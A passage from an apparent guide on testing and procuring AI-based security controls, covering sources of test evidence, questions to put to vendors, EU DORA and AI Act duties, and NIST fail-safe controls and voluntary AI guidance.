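| Vendor | Can reach internal limits and components that customers cannot | Chooses what to test and publish |
| Independent laboratory | Tests competing products in the same way | Covers few faults, and not the firm's settings |
| The firm itself | Uses its own software, settings and staff | Has few real attacks and little access to the product's internals |
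| Public incident reports | Describe real load, confusion and recovery | Rarely cover silent failures |

A vendor's tests deserve attention when they include unfavorable results, as Microsoft's phishing trial did. Microsoft says it maintains its isolation threshold at 99% precision, but this figure is harder to use because a buyer also needs to know how precise the control is when a dependency fails.

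Independent laboratories are the best place to compare products. AV-Comparatives' offline scans showed large differences between antivirus products that did almost equally well online. A buyer could use such results to shorten a list of candidates, then run in-house any tests the laboratory did not.

Incident reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often. Cloudflare published detailed accounts of its two outages in 2025, so its customers know more about its weaknesses than about those of a vendor that publishes nothing. Buyers should not penalize a company for reporting more. They also should not treat a clean public record as evidence of reliability, because a control that wrongly closes alerts may never cause an incident that anyone traces back to it.

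In-house tests are also biased if the team that chose the product runs them. A colleague from another department can set the pass marks and choose which faults to test.

Evidence from different producers may also share a source. If a laboratory uses the vendor's recommended settings and the firm replays the vendor's sample files, good results from the vendor, the laboratory and the firm may all reflect the same favorable setup.

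*What Article 15 actually asks for*, a newsletter article from EU AI Regulation Decoded, warns that "robustness testing" often refers only to accuracy on held-out data. A compliance checklist can also be vague. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests yes-or-no checks, such as whether a company has documented its error rates and limits and tested the system under difficult or imperfect conditions. A buyer who gets a "yes" still has to read the test report to learn whether the system passed.

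A buyer should ask the vendor for:

- the product version, settings and date for every test result, with the number of trials and failures as well as the percentage
- a list of the outside services the control uses, and the value it records when each one sends nothing
- every fixed limit on input files, and what happens above it
- false-positive rates with the cloud service disconnected
- advance notice of model changes, and a way to return to the previous version
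- a demonstration of releasing several hundred quarantined messages or isolated laptops at once
- a log that includes the data behind each automated action and any data that was missing
- reports on past failures, including those that caused no outage
- written permission to run fault tests, since a license may restrict them

If a vendor refuses to provide an item, the firm can list it under "not tested" and decide whether it can accept the risk. If the vendor won't let customers disconnect the cloud service in a laboratory, that would be a good reason to limit the control to giving advice.

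### Binding duties

The most direct legal duties apply to financial firms in the European Union, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. All but the very smallest firms must test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. This includes a bank's security control if it supports such a function. The testers may be employees, but they must be independent, and the firm must check that it has fully fixed every weakness they find.

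DORA leaves the choice of tests largely to the firm. It lists scenario-based and end-to-end tests among the suitable types but does not mention machine learning or blank data fields. The European Union's more detailed technical standards, also binding, cover situations closer to the faults of AI-based security controls. Under these standards, tests of continuity plans must use severe but plausible scenarios and challenge the plans' assumptions. Recovery plans must consider a supplier's failure and a function whose quality "deteriorates to an unacceptable level". The quoted phrase could describe a detector that keeps running on bad data.

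The standards also require firms to report deficiencies from continuity tests to the management body. If a firm leaves a weakness uncorrected, it must explain the criteria for accepting the remaining risk in its review of risk management. The one-page record contains most of the information needed for this explanation.

Financial firms that regulators select must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. According to the European Commission, the detailed rules follow TIBER-EU, an existing European testing framework. Because the test is a red-team exercise, a bank could pass it without learning what its malware detector does when a reputation service fails.

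Under DORA, contracts for services that support critical functions must let the financial firm inspect and audit the supplier, and must require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service. Buyers outside finance do not have these rights under DORA but can ask for the same terms.

The EU's AI Act contains a more general duty. Under *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. The supplier must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, so backup plans are optional. The article sets no failure rate and prescribes no test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these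 provisions.

These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Technical standards that would help suppliers show compliance are also late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with later updates.

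Most security controls will probably fall outside Article 15. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty or exemption by itself. The Commission's draft guidelines take the same position, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

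The boundary is less clear for controls that act on physical systems. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a tool that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders. That tool is not high-risk, but it only alerts staff and operates independently of the systems that run the grid. A control that could automatically isolate a grid operator's computer would be different. Under the July amendment, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the owner of such a control needs legal advice.

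An earlier Commission document took a stricter view of AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices, according to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*. The July amendment may have narrowed that view, because it excludes products that need outside assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety.

In the United States, federal agencies must select safeguards from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, also known as SP 800-53. Private companies can adopt the catalog voluntarily or agree to it in a contract. Three of its entries deal with failure, and they leave blanks for each organization to fill in. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* and the same site's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* reproduce two of them, and UpGuard's *CP-12* explains the third, safe mode. The firm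 could complete them like this:

| Entry | The firm's version |
|---|---|
| SC-24, fail in known state | If reputation data is missing, the control stops isolating laptops and keeps its list of those already isolated |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | If the control loses contact with its management server, it alerts the analyst on duty, who follows written steps |
| CP-12, safe mode | After 20 isolations in an hour, the control may only raise alerts until a person restores normal operation |

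Only SC-24 is in the standard set for high-impact federal systems. Cloudaware's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* shows that it is also in the strictest set for cloud services sold to the government. Agencies add the other two where they see a need. None of the entries prescribes one safe state for every system, so an agency could choose to fail open and still comply. Testers still need to see how the agency filled in the blanks, because those entries define the behavior that a test should confirm.

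### Voluntary guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, comes closest to addressing these tests. It recommends that organizations show that an AI system can fail safely, particularly beyond its knowledge limits, and that the remaining risk stays within their tolerance. For a malware detector, this would include showing that it fails safely when a program is unfamiliar or data is missing. The framework is voluntary and leaves each organization to define "safely" and choose its own tests. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure, according to AlgeriaTech.

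NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI is also voluntary, and it is unfinished. In the draft, Megas and colleagues advise organizations to keep checking whether AI defenses are mature enough for their needs. The comment period closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November the project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", but the draft keeps its old title.

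Voluntary guidance can gain force later. KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators may use the profile as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. A contract can also make a recommendation binding. A vendor that claims to "follow" the profile is referring to a preliminary draft, so the buyer should ask which recommendations the vendor has adopted and what tests support the claim.
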